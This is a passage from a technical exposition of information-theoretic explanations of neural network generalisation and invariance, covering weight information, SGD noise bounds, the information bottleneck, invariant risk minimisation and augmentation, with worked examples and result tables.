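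### From curvature to Shannon information

Low curvature reduces the Gaussian measure of information, but the argument needs a low I(W;S), which Achille and colleagues approximate directly. If a single number s describes the training set and there is one weight, their approximation is

I(W;S) ≈ H(s) − ½ log(2πeβ/(a²F)),

where a is how far the final weight moves per unit change in s. Halving a saves 0.69 nats, as does reducing F to a quarter. Information is low if the minimum is flat and training is stable, meaning that a change in the data moves the final weights only a little. Rescaling the weight by c multiplies a by c and divides F by c², so it has no effect.

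The approximation assumes that the weights almost determine which training set produced them, and so contain a lot of information about it. The approximation is therefore least reliable when that information is low, which is the case the theory requires.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Weights at a flat minimum need little information | derived for a quadratic approximation of the loss, up to an arbitrary constant |
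| Minibatch noise acts like a temperature η/B | approximation for small steps |
| Noise leaves sharp minima sooner | proved for isotropic noise and small steps, extended by other work to SGD's noise |
| One example barely changes the final weights | proved by Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) for smooth convex losses, with a weaker bound for other losses |
| Flatness and stability give low I(W;S) | approximation |

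### Experiments with batch size

Achille and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes over the data with different batch sizes. Smaller batches gave a much smaller trace of the Fisher matrix, as the temperature argument predicts. The trace also rose with the number of classes, as described earlier. In a toy model that estimates a mean, they ran SGD many times and found that smaller batches moved the final weights away from the sharp region.

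The smaller Fisher trace in the ResNet experiment could partly reflect more training. Over 30 passes, a batch ten times smaller means ten times as many steps, and the Fisher matrix shrinks as a network becomes more confident in its predictions. The experiment also didn't test whether the flatter networks had a smaller generalisation gap.

Peng and colleagues compared flatness with the generalisation gap by training six ResNet-18 networks on separate sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for each combination of learning rate and batch size. The gap shrank as the batches got smaller, and the curvature of the training loss partly followed this trend.

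However, the total curvature on held-out images was orders of magnitude larger than on training images, and it moved in the wrong direction when batches were large or learning rates small. A minimum that is flat for the training images can therefore be sharp for new ones, so coarse weights that don't raise the training loss might still raise the test loss substantially.

SGD's noise may also be unnecessary for reaching flat minima. Picking a network at random from all those that fit the data, as in *Deep lifts*, is more likely to land in a large region of good weights than a small one, so it favours flat minima without any optimiser.

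### Adding noise at every step

Another approach bounds the information by following the weights through training. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* traces it to Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), who in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* studied training that adds Gaussian noise to every weight after each step. One example is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds this noise to SGD.

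1. The final weights depend on the data only through the path of weights during training, so they contain no more information than the path does.
2. By the chain rule, the information in the path is the sum of what each step reveals, given the weights before it.
3. In one step, the data can move the weights by at most η_t G, where G is the largest possible length of the gradient. If the noise has standard deviation s_t, the step reveals at most η_t²G²/(2s_t²) nats.

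Adding up the bounds for each step gives a bound on I(W;S), which Xu and Raginsky's theorem turns into a bound on the gap. For example, suppose the loss is between 0 and 1, G = 1, and training makes ten passes over 50,000 examples, using one example per step. If the learning rate at step t is 1/t and the noise variance equals the learning rate, as Pensia and colleagues describe for SGLD in practice, the final weights contain at most 7.1 nats of information about the training data, and the gap is at most about 0.008.

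The noise in this example is far larger than the effect of the data. At step 10,000, the data can move the weights by at most 0.0001, while the noise on a million weights has a total length of about 10. In practice, adding noise tends to make networks fit their training data worse. The theorem requires added noise at every step, so it does not cover plain SGD.

### Imaginary noise

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, avoid this by adding noise only in the proof, which leaves training unchanged. The proof uses a second, hypothetical path that makes the same updates as training but adds Gaussian noise after each one, so it ends at the real final weights plus the accumulated noise.

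To limit the information in the imaginary path, the proof compares each step with a guess made without the training set, which uses the gradient of the expected loss on new data. The step and the guess are Gaussians with the same variance, so their divergence depends only on the distance between their centres. This distance has two sources: the batch gradient differs from the gradient on new data, and the gradient changes between the real path and the imaginary one. Let V_t and Γ_t be the average squares of these two differences. For a loss between 0 and 1, the result is

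|expected gap| ≤ √((1/n) Σ η_t²(V_t + Γ_t)/s_t²) + |D|,

where D is how differently the accumulated noise changes the loss on new data and on the training set. More imaginary noise shrinks the first term but usually enlarges the second. If the final weights lie in a flat region for both sets of data, D is small even with a lot of noise, so this bound does reward flatness.

The bound can also be used to answer Dinh and colleagues' objection about rescaling. It holds for Gaussian noise of any shape, so if someone rescales the weights, the noise can be rescaled to match. Neu and colleagues claim only that this answers the most elementary concerns about rescaling.

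With a smooth loss, one pass over the data and batches of about √n examples, the bound can shrink like 1/√n. With small batches and the usual learning rate of order 1/√n, it doesn't shrink. A learning rate of order 1/n makes the bound shrink like n^(−1/3), but such small steps may fit the data poorly. The simplified bound also grows with the number of weights.

Larger batches reduce V_t and improve the bound, but in practice they often increase test error. Neu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, and also that their analysis does not explain why SGD reaches weights that generalise well. Wang and Mao tightened the bound in 2022, but when Peng and colleagues computed the new version for ResNet-18, it rose as the batches got smaller, while the true generalisation gap fell.

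### Noise that depends on the training run

Neu and colleagues have to fix the noise before training. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the noise at each step depend on earlier weights and gradients. For instance, the noise could be larger for weights whose past gradients were small.

But noise chosen from past gradients can itself reveal the training data. The guess in the proof must not use the data, so its noise may have a different variance from the real path's imaginary noise. If the ratio of the two variances is r for all k weights, the mismatch adds (k/2)(r − 1 − log r) nats at every step. For a million weights and variances that differ by 10%, this is about 2,300 nats per step, which makes the bound vacuous within a few dozen steps on 50,000 examples. The penalty disappears if the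 noise can be worked out from the imaginary path alone, or from random numbers unrelated to the data. Partohaghighi proposes ways to estimate the terms during training but reports no measured values, so it is unclear whether the extra freedom in choosing the noise gives a tighter bound in practice.

Peng and colleagues go further and let the imaginary path depend on the whole run, including the training set and the final weights. They shift the final weights towards the average result of training on other datasets, mainly along flat directions, and then add a little noise. The shifted weights contain less information about the training set, but the bound adds a penalty for any difference between the shift's effects on training loss and test loss. According to this bound, a network generalises well if its final weights vary between training sets mostly along flat directions.

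For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new bound was a few per cent above the measured generalisation gap, and both fell as the batch size decreased. The term that limits the information was about 1 in Wang and Mao's bound, about 0.01 in a version by Neu and colleagues, and about 0.00000001 in the new bound. The noise that works best for the new bound is also more realistic. Over tens of thousands of steps, it adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.002 on every weight, compared with roughly 0.5 for Wang and Mao's bound.

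The close match is weak evidence about weight information, though. By definition, the penalty for the shift equals the gap of the original weights minus the gap of the shifted ones. In the main experiments, the shift removes nearly all the dependence on the training set, so the shifted weights have almost no gap and the penalty nearly equals the measured gap. Peng and colleagues estimate the penalty from gradients on held-out data, which they consider the main limitation of their bound.

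Their method also gives a useful bound for gradient descent on the convex problems in the previous section. They shift the weights to their average given all the training examples but one. Given those examples, the shifted weights contain no information about the one left out, so the information term vanishes. The remaining bound is proportional to the typical distance between the weights and this average, which measures stability. For suitable learning rates and numbers of steps, the bound shrinks like 1/√n, even though the training examples can still be identified from the original weights.

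## Why a minimal representation ignores nuisances

The argument for invariance also requires showing that compressed activations Z are invariant. The proof is short and doesn't depend on weights or networks, so it holds for any representation.

### The proof

Achille and Soatto prove that I(Z;V) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y), assuming that Z depends on Y and V only through X, that V is independent of the label Y, and that Z is sufficient.

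1. Since Z depends on Y and V only through X, the data processing inequality gives I(Z;Y,V) ≤ I(Z;X).
2. By the chain rule, I(Z;Y,V) = I(Z;V) + I(Z;Y|V). Therefore I(Z;V) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y|V).
3. V is independent of Y, so H(Y|V) = H(Y) and I(Z;Y|V) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,V). Learning V in addition to Z can't increase the uncertainty about Y, so this is at least H(Y) − H(Y|Z), which is I(Z;Y).
4. Z is sufficient, so I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Substituting this into step 2 gives the claim.

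Only step 4 uses sufficiency, so the bound I(Z;V) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y) holds for every Z, including the representations in real networks, which are rarely exactly sufficient. The right-hand side equals I(Z;X|Y), the information that Z contains about the input beyond the label. The information that Z contains about a nuisance can reach this limit.

The limit is useful only if Z is heavily compressed. In the test case of digits under ten random squares, each square has 625 possible positions, so the arrangement contains about 49 nats and the label contains 2.3. If Z holds more than about 52 nats about the image, the limit is higher than the 49 nats in the arrangement.

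The activation bottleneck penalises I(Z;X), which includes the information about the label. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) warns that a strong penalty may therefore remove useful features along with nuisances, and penalises I(Z;X|Y) instead. The two penalties are closely related, because I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y). Up to a constant, the activation bottleneck is

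(1 − β) H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X|Y).

For β below 1, the activation bottleneck and its conditional version have the same solutions, but at different values of β. At β = 1 or above, a Z that contains no information minimises the activation bottleneck, whereas the conditional version rewards prediction at every β.

### One label bit and three nuisance bits

Suppose X consists of four independent fair bits. One is the label Y, and the other three make up the nuisance V, so I(X;Y) = 1 bit. All values in the table are in bits.

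| What Z records | I(Z;X) | Limit on I(Z;V) | Actual I(Z;V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four bits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The label and one nuisance bit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The label and whether two of the nuisance bits match | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The label | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Z records whether two nuisance bits match. Z then contains no information about either bit alone, but it contains one bit about the pair. Testing the nuisances one at a time would therefore lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that Z ignores them. Compressing Z until it keeps only information about the label removes this information too, without requiring a list of the nuisances.

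### The worst nuisance

The limit is exact in every row of the table because the label and the nuisance together determine X. The nuisance that Achille and Soatto construct for any discrete label has the same property. If X is a single number, V can be the percentile of X among inputs with the same label, with ties broken at random. Percentiles are spread evenly within every class, so V is independent of the label, and the label and percentile together determine X. The same construction works for images because a single number can encode an image without loss, although the percentile then has no visual meaning.

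For this V, step 1 of the proof is an equality, and

I(Z;V) = I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) − ε, where ε = H(Y|X) − H(Y|Z,V).

The residual ε lies between 0 and H(Y|X), so it is zero if the input determines the label. In that case, a sufficient Z is invariant to all nuisances if and only if it is minimal. A minimal Z has I(Z;X) = I(X;Y), so the limit on its information about any nuisance is zero. If a sufficient Z is not minimal, its information about the percentile is exactly the excess, I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

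The equivalence between minimality and invariance can fail when the input leaves the label uncertain. Suppose X is one fair bit that matches the label 90% of the time, and the nuisance V is a percentile. In the middle 80% of percentiles, X equals the label, and in the other 20%, the percentile alone determines X. A sufficient Z has to keep X, so a minimal Z has I(Z;X) = 1 bit, while I(X;Y) is 0.53 bits. The limit on I(Z;V) is the difference, 0.47 bits. I(Z;V) is 0.2 bits, so ε is 0.27 bits and the minimal representation is not invariant to V.

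Achille and Soatto argue that H(Y|X) is usually zero or much smaller than I(Z;X), so the residual hardly matters. The argument is reasonable for clear photographs that people have labelled. It is less convincing for predicting the next word of a text, because the next word is often uncertain even with the best possible model.

### A background that predicts the label

Networks trained to tell cows from camels can rely on the background, because cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Suppose the two animals are equally common and the background matches the animal in 95% of the training photographs. The background then carries 0.71 bits about the label, so it doesn't meet the definition of a nuisance. Step 3 of the proof fails because H(Y|V) is 0.29 bits instead of 1.

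Compression still helps when the animal's shape always determines the label. A Z that records only the animal contains 1 bit about the photograph. Recording the background too would add 0.29 bits without improving the prediction, so a minimal Z leaves it out. Z still carries 0.71 bits about the background, but only because the label it contains is correlated with the background.

Now suppose that the photographs are blurred and shape identifies the animal only 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the background. Shape alone gives 0.53 bits about the label, while shape and background together give 0.83, so a sufficient Z must keep the background. When the two disagree, the background is right about two times in three, so the most accurate classifier for these photographs follows the background and is right 95% of the time. If Z has room for only one of the two features, it should keep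 the background rather than shape, so compression makes the problem worse.

If the background matches the animal in only 5% of new photographs, this classifier's accuracy falls to 5%, while a classifier that uses shape is still right 90% of the time. The inequality allows this because all its quantities are averages over a single distribution of inputs and labels. Achille and Soatto note that they don't explicitly assume that test data have the same distribution as training data, but they do assume sufficiency, which may be impossible to achieve if the test distribution is entirely different. Even sufficiency on the new photographs wouldn't guarantee accuracy. A Z that records both shape and background is sufficient for old and new photographs, but the classifier that takes Z as input has learned the old relation between background and label.

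If the background matched the animal in every training photograph, the two would be the same random bit. A Z that recorded the background would have the same mutual information with X, Y and V as one that recorded the animal, so no penalty on information could favour the animal.

### Comparing environments

Data from several sources can help separate the animal from its background. If the background matches the animal 95% of the time in one country and 80% in another, the best way to use the background differs between the countries, while the best way to use the animal's shape stays the same. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method from 2019, looks for a representation on which the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment.

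*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero et al., 2021) shows that which method works depends on whether shape determines the label. If it does, IRM may fail. In the paper's simplest example, shape and background are one bit each. Every linear classifier that gives shape more weight than background makes no errors in any environment, so IRM can't distinguish between these classifiers, however many environments there are. A bottleneck can, because recording both features takes more information than recording shape alone. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) also links nuisance removal by compression to the case where shape determines the label.

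If shape leaves the label uncertain, a bottleneck alone may select the background, as with the blurred photographs. Ruling that out requires comparing environments, so Ahuja and colleagues combine the two methods. Among the classifiers that fit the data well and are optimal in every environment, they choose the one whose output has the lowest entropy.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proves that, for linear models, combining invariant risk minimisation with an information bottleneck generalises to new environments in two settings. The first is classification where shape determines the label and the background is a linear function of shape plus noise. The second is regression where shape does not fully determine the label, which requires more than twice as many training environments as input dimensions. The classification result also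 requires that shapes in new environments stay within the range seen in training. Without this condition, no algorithm has a guarantee if a gap separates the classes, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well and new examples might fall between them.

The experiments penalised the variance of the output instead of its entropy, since a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance. The table shows accuracy in per cent on data with changed correlations.

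| Data | Does the object settle the label? | Ordinary training | With bottleneck | With IRM | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, clean labels | yes | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, noisy labels | no | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita (wild animals) | assumed | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO (everyday objects) | assumed | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

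The results for digits fit the theory. With noisy labels, the bottleneck alone raised accuracy only to about chance level for two classes. On the photographs, the bottleneck alone did better than the combination, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to imperfect tuning. The combination also failed in one synthetic test with six environments where shape determined the label. Its error rate was 43%, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone.

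Ordinary gradient descent eventually drops the background in the two-bit example, but slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that, when the background matches the label 90% of the time, ordinary training still leaves the background's weight at 9% or more of the shape's after the time that training with the variance penalty takes to reduce it to 0.1%.

Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found cases where even the combined method chooses the background. In one, shape is a number whose sign gives the label:

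| Environment | Background | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −2 | −3 or −1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 1 or 3 |
| New | 1 | −1 or 3 |

The sign of the background gives the right label in both training environments. The background is also constant within each environment, so its entropy there is zero, while the shape's is one bit. The combined method therefore picks the background and is wrong half the time in the new environment. In the other example, the shape takes six values and the background only two, one for each label. The method again picks the background, and it gets every label wrong in a new environment where the two backgrounds are swapped.

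Both failures occur because the background separates the classes perfectly in every training environment and is simpler than the shape. Deng and Jia propose a method that adds supervision on counterfactual inputs, so it uses more than the training environments.

### When a shortcut is cheaper to learn

A limit on weight information can also favour simple but unreliable features. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same idea as Hinton and van Camp, that the best model gives the shortest message. A model's score is its own code length plus N times the extra bits per label caused by its imperfect predictions, where N is the number of examples. The table uses invented numbers for three models.

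| Model | Code length | Extra bits per label | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 20,000 | Total for 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the background | 100 | 0.3 | **400** | 6,100 | 300,100 |
| Uses the shape | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | **2,000** | 51,000 |
| Uses every cue, including signs of where the photograph was taken | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | **10,000** |

The shape model has the shortest message for between 3,600 and 180,000 examples. Fewer examples don't justify its longer code. With more, learning the complicated cues makes the message shorter, but those cues may not hold in a new place. More data can therefore make a model more or less robust.

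The weight bottleneck multiplies the code length by β, which affects the choice of model in the same way as dividing the number of examples by β. At β = 2, the bottleneck selects the shape model between 7,200 and 360,000 examples. With a stronger penalty, the network needs more examples before it learns complicated local cues, but it also needs more before it stops relying on the shortcut.

Marty and colleagues tested this theory by training networks to classify digits as small or large. Each image also had a colour that was partly predictive of the label and a watermark from a set of patterns specific to its environment. As the training set grew, the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts.

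A shortcut may also be hard to remove at a single point in the network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier blocks of image classifiers contribute more to encoding the misleading feature, and later blocks more to forgetting the useful one. Compressing one layer's activations can't restore a useful feature that an earlier layer has lost.

### Compression, built-in symmetry and augmentation

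Invariance usually comes from methods other than compression. Designers often build it into the network. Feature averaging, for instance, averages the output over all rotated copies of the input. If the rotations are the four multiples of 90 degrees, the averaged output is exactly the same for all four versions of any image. Another common method is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples with the same labels.

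| Method | What the designer must specify | Where invariance holds |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in symmetry | the transformations | for every input |
| Augmentation | a way to generate transformed examples | approximately, for inputs like the augmented training data |
| Compression | nothing about the nuisance | on average, for inputs distributed like the training data |

Augmentation can turn a misleading feature into a nuisance. If a program replaces the background of each cow or camel with a random one, the background no longer predicts the label in the training data, so the inequality applies to the background. Augmentation can also destroy useful information. For example, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it look like a 9.

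Augmentation doesn't guarantee an invariant network, however. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020), Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues trained networks on either handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, augmented with rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. After training, the outputs for new images of the same type varied little between rotations. But as the digit network became more consistent on digits, its outputs for rotated clothing varied more. They prove that augmentation leads to exact invariance for a linear model with a strictly convex loss, but this result does not extend to deep networks.

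Compression can handle nuisances that no simple transformation describes, such as handwriting style. An architecture can also compress through pooling layers or noise, without a specified symmetry. If a layer Z₂ receives its input only from Z₁ and is still sufficient, the same proof gives I(Z₂;V) ≤ I(Z₁;Z₂) − I(X;Y), so a narrow channel between the layers limits how much information Z₂ can carry about any nuisance.

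### How invariance tightens generalisation bounds

The relation between information and invariance also works in reverse, because an invariant network needs less information to describe. Lyle and colleagues assume that the data distribution is symmetric, so a rotated image is exactly as likely as the original and has the same label. Feature averaging turns a network f into an invariant function f°, and many different networks give the same f°. By the data processing inequality for KL divergence,

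KL(Q°‖P°) ≤ KL(Q‖P),

where Q° and P° are the distributions of f° when f comes from Q and P. Feature averaging therefore reduces the penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound, or at worst leaves it unchanged.

Lyle and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of k inputs whose order doesn't matter. Averaging over all orderings replaces the k weights with their mean. If the prior P and the posterior Q are Gaussians and Q's standard deviation is a tenth of P's, the difference in width adds 1.81 nats per weight to the KL divergence. For 100 weights, averaging reduces this part from 181 nats to 1.81. Averaging can't increase the rest of the divergence, which depends on how far the weights moved from the prior's mean.

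Augmentation doesn't reduce the divergence in this way, since it changes the training data but not the set of functions. Lyle and colleagues prove that the PAC-Bayes bound still holds for augmented data, although the transformed copies aren't independent examples. Augmentation also makes the training loss a less noisy estimate of the expected loss. Lyle and colleagues recommend averaging a trained network's outputs over transformations, even if it was trained with augmentation, because averaging never increases the expected loss when the loss is convex.

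A network for clothing images trained with exact averaging over four rotations reached a lower training loss but overfitted. When trained with averaging over a few random rotations, the network came to depend on the averaging and did worse without it.

The reduced divergence is hard to compute for a deep network, so they compared ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds for three networks that classify household objects from lists of points in space, where the order of the points doesn't matter.

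| Network | Training error | Test error | KL divergence (nats) | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no built-in symmetry | 0.2% | 65% | 24,957 | 175% |
| Invariant to some reorderings | 17.2% | 24.8% | 1,992 | 67% |
| Invariant to all reorderings | 24% | 24.5% | 944 | 53.3% |

The bounds have the expected order, but the networks also differ in their layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry. Full invariance also improved the bound much more than the test error, and the errors need not follow the same order as their upper bounds.

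Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, drop the assumption of symmetric data. They bound the difference between the expected loss on new, untransformed data and the average loss on the augmented training set. They assume that the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian, both over the augmented distribution and over the transformations of any single example. The bound is σ times the sum of three terms:

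- **Shift:** √(2 KL(D‖D′)), where D is the original data distribution and D′ the augmented one.
- **Dependence on examples:** the average of √(2 I(S_i;W)) over the training examples, for a loss averaged over transformations.
- **Dependence on transformations:** the average of √(2 I(G;W)) over the random transformations G, with the example that G transforms held fixed.

If the data are symmetric and the transformations uniformly random, as Lyle and colleagues assume, D′ equals D and the shift term is zero. Otherwise this term doesn't shrink as the training set grows, so it can outweigh any benefit. One of their examples estimates the mean of a Gaussian after adding Gaussian noise to the data. In one dimension with 1,000 examples, the dependence on examples contributes about 0.032σ without augmentation, which is the most augmentation could remove. Noise with a tenth of the data's variance adds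 0.066σ through the shift term alone.

Bouyahia and colleagues measure the strength of an augmentation by its group diameter, which they define as the average distance that the transformations move an input, maximised over all inputs. If the data density is smooth and the augmented density is bounded away from zero, the squared shift term is at most proportional to the diameter. The diameter also limits the dependence on transformations, provided that similar transformed examples lead to similar distributions of trained weights. They prove that averaging over transformations reduces the dependence on examples if the data are symmetric, but they don't give an explicit formula for this in terms of the diameter.

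The estimated bound for convolutional networks on images of digits and clothing rose as random rotations and shifts became stronger, and it followed the measured gap closely. Its largest term measures how far the transformed images depart from the originals, while the two information terms stayed fairly stable. The bound therefore followed the gap mainly because of the change in the images, which is little evidence that augmentation works by reducing the information in the weights.

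## How weight information limits what the activations carry

The previous section showed that compressed activations ignore nuisances. The argument for invariance still needs a link from the weights, which hold information about past examples, to the activations for a new input. Because the weights multiply the input, noise on the weights becomes noise on the activations and hides details of the input.

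### One noisy unit

Achille and Soatto prove their main result for a linear layer, Z = WX. Each weight is a trained value ŵ times a random factor ε with mean 1. The logarithm of ε is Gaussian with variance α, so ε has variance e^α − 1. The standard deviation of the noise is 10% of ŵ at α = 0.01 and 131% at α = 1. The noise is drawn separately for each weight and each input.

For a single unit, which outputs Σ ε_j ŵ_j X_j, the argument goes as follows.

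1. For a given input x, the noise in the output has variance (e^α − 1) Σ ŵ_j² x_j².
2. The noiseless output, Σ ŵ_j X_j, varies from input to input. If the components of X are uncorrelated and average zero, its variance is Σ ŵ_j² E[X_j²].
3. The variance of this signal is therefore 1/(e^α − 1) times the average variance of the noise. The trained weights cancel, so larger weights don't help the signal.
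4. If signal and noise are Gaussian, the unit carries ½ log(1 + signal variance/noise variance) nats about the input. Substituting the ratio gives g(α) = −½ log(1 − e^(−α)).

This is 2.31 nats at α = 0.01 and 0.23 nats at α = 1. The paper describes g as an increasing function, but g decreases as α rises and increases with the information in the weights.

### Total correlation

A layer has many units, and their outputs may repeat one another. The total correlation of Z measures this:

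TC(Z) = KL(p(z)‖∏ p(z_i)),

where p(z) is the joint distribution of the outputs and p(z_i) is the distribution of one of them. It is zero if the outputs are independent. Achille and Soatto then call Z disentangled. If two units both record the same fair coin toss, the total correlation is 0.69 nats.

Because the units have separate noise, the information that each carries about X, added up over the units, equals I(Z;X) + TC(Z). The proof splits a logarithm in the same way as the earlier proof that Q̄ is the best prior. Dividing by the number of units, dim(Z), gives the theorem:

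g(α) ≤ [I(Z;X) + TC(Z)] / dim(Z) ≤ g(α) + c.

The correction c arises because the noise in step 1 is stronger for some inputs than for others. The correction is at most 1 and shrinks in proportion to 1/dim(X).

The theorem fixes the sum of the two terms, but invariance depends only on I(Z;X). The table compares two layers of 100 units, using the Gaussian formula and ignoring c.

| Layer | α | Sum of both terms | TC(Z) | I(Z;X) |
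|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units have the same trained weights | 0.01 | 231 | 226 | 4.6 |
| The units' outputs are independent | 1 | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second layer has far noisier weights, but its activations carry five times as much information about the input because the first layer's 100 units are all noisy copies of one number. So reducing the information in the weights lowers the upper bound on I(Z;X), but I(Z;X) itself doesn't necessarily fall if the trained weights also change.

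### How strong the invariance guarantee is

Since total correlation is never negative, I(Z;X) is at most dim(Z) × (g(α) + c). The previous section's inequality, I(Z;V) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y), turns this into a limit on the information about any nuisance. For 100 units that retain the full 2.30 nats of a ten-class label, again ignoring c:

| α | Typical noise, relative to the weight | g(α) | Limit on I(Z;X) | Limit on I(Z;V) |
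|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.31 | 231 | 228 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.18 | 118 | 115 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 23 | 21 |
| 2.75 | 3.8 | 0.033 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

The arrangement of the ten random squares on a digit contains about 49 nats. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in the first two rows, because the activations could record the whole arrangement. At α = 1 they could still record 21 of the 49 nats. Guaranteeing that the activations are within one nat of minimal requires noise nearly four times the size of the weights, and even more for a layer of 1,000 units. The network also has to keep classifying correctly under that noise. The theorem therefore describes a real pressure towards invariance, but moderate noise is far from enough to guarantee it.

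### Assumptions

The limits depend on several conditions, some of which ordinary networks violate.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Each unit's output is roughly Gaussian, both overall and for a given input | the formula in step 4 is wrong |
| The components of X are uncorrelated | the upper limit fails |
| The kurtosis of each component, which measures how often it takes extreme values, is bounded | the correction c may not shrink |
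| The components of X average zero | the lower limit fails |

Achille and Soatto state the first three conditions. Their proof covers only the upper limit, and the lower limit also needs the fourth. For example, an input that never changes satisfies the first three, but no unit can carry information about it. Components that are never negative, such as ReLU outputs, don't average zero. This violation is mild if they come from Gaussian signals, because a unit at α = 1 then carries about 0.17 nats instead of 0.23.

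Correlation between inputs matters much more. Suppose that all 784 pixels of an image shared one random Gaussian value. A unit with equal weights on every pixel would average out most of its noise and carry about 3.7 nats at α = 1, sixteen times the stated limit. Pixels in real images are less correlated than this, but neighbouring ones are usually similar. The proof also treats the squares of the inputs as uncorrelated, and it requires many weights of comparable size, because a unit dominated by one weight can't average out its noise.

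### From noise back to weight information

So far the limit depends on α. To restate it in terms of weight information, Achille and Soatto use their formula from an earlier section, −½ Σ log α_i with the arbitrary constant set to zero. If all k weights of a layer have the same α, the information is I = −(k/2) log α, and therefore

α = exp(−2I/k).

The paper prints exp(−I/k), which leaves out the factor of 2. For weights that hold 2.30 nats each, the correct relation gives α = 0.01 and a limit of 2.31 nats per unit, while the printed one gives α = 0.1 and 1.18 nats.

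For small α, the correct g(α) is close to −½ log α, which is the information in one weight. Each unit can therefore carry about as many nats about a new input as one of its weights holds about the training set. For example, a layer with 784 inputs and 100 units has 78,400 weights. At α = 0.01, the weights hold about 180,000 nats, but the activations carry at most about 231.

The zero point of this scale is arbitrary, and limiting the prior to a finite range, as in an earlier section, doesn't give a natural choice either. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, studied a model with one weight and one training example under the log-uniform prior. As they widened the range of allowed weights, the average weight after training could tend to zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how fast the two ends of the range moved apart. They suggest dropping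 the Bayesian interpretation and treating the objective as ordinary training with a penalty.

Noise in the weights limits what the activations carry, but the Shannon information I(W;S) can be low without any noise. It is zero for the earlier learner that always returns the same weights, yet if those weights are precise, Z = WX may preserve every detail of the input. A low I(W;S) therefore guarantees a small generalisation gap but does not imply invariance. The guarantee about the activations requires a measure that increases with the precision of the weights, whether or not that precision came from the data, as the log-uniform measure does.

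### Several layers

In a network with several layers, information about the input has to pass through each of them, so by the data processing inequality the final activations can't carry more than any single layer lets through. Let layer k turn d_k numbers into d_{k+1} numbers, with noise α_k on its weights and then any fixed function such as a ReLU. The limit on the last layer's activations Z_L is

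I(Z_L;X) ≤ min_k d_{k+1} [g(α_k) + 1].

For example, a layer with 300 units at α = 1 allows 369 nats and a following layer with 100 units at α = 0.1 allows 218, so the limit for the whole network is 218 nats.

The paper states this limit with d_k in place of d_{k+1}, although its proof gives the version above. The printed limit is too low for layers with more outputs than inputs. By the Gaussian formula, 1,000 units that each receive the same ten inputs can together carry about 20 nats at α = 1, because their separate noise averages out. The printed limit for this layer is 12 nats.

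The added 1 replaces the correction c with its largest possible value, so the limit can never fall below the number of units in the narrowest layer, however strong the noise. For ten units that is 10 nats, more than four times the label's 2.30 nats. With many uncorrelated inputs, c is much smaller than 1, and using its actual value gives a lower limit.

Achille and Soatto add that the limit for several layers may be loose even when the limit for each layer is tight, because each layer's limit caps how much information can pass through it, but the information that passes need not concern X. They expect the early layers to drop most of the information and the final layers to let most of the rest through.

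### Networks without noise

Ordinary networks have fixed weights and no noise when in use. Their activations may therefore determine the input completely, which would make them far from minimal. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that the last-layer activations of image classifiers hold enough information to reconstruct the original picture.

Their 2019 paper therefore counts only the information that the network uses. Suppose a unit records where the squares are, but the next layer multiplies its output by zero. Random changes to the weights feeding that unit scramble the record without affecting any prediction. The paper defines the effective information in the activations as I(X;Z_n), where Z_n are the activations after adding Gaussian noise n with covariance βF⁻¹ to the weights, and F is the Fisher information matrix of the weights. This noise is strong in directions that hardly affect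 predictions and weak in the others.

The next step connects this quantity to F. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the weights, and D the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input. If β is small, the noise changes the activations by about Jn, which is Gaussian with covariance βJF⁻¹Jᵀ. The Fisher information that the activations carry about the input, which measures how well small changes in the input show through the noise, is then

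(1/β) Dᵀ (JF⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹ D.

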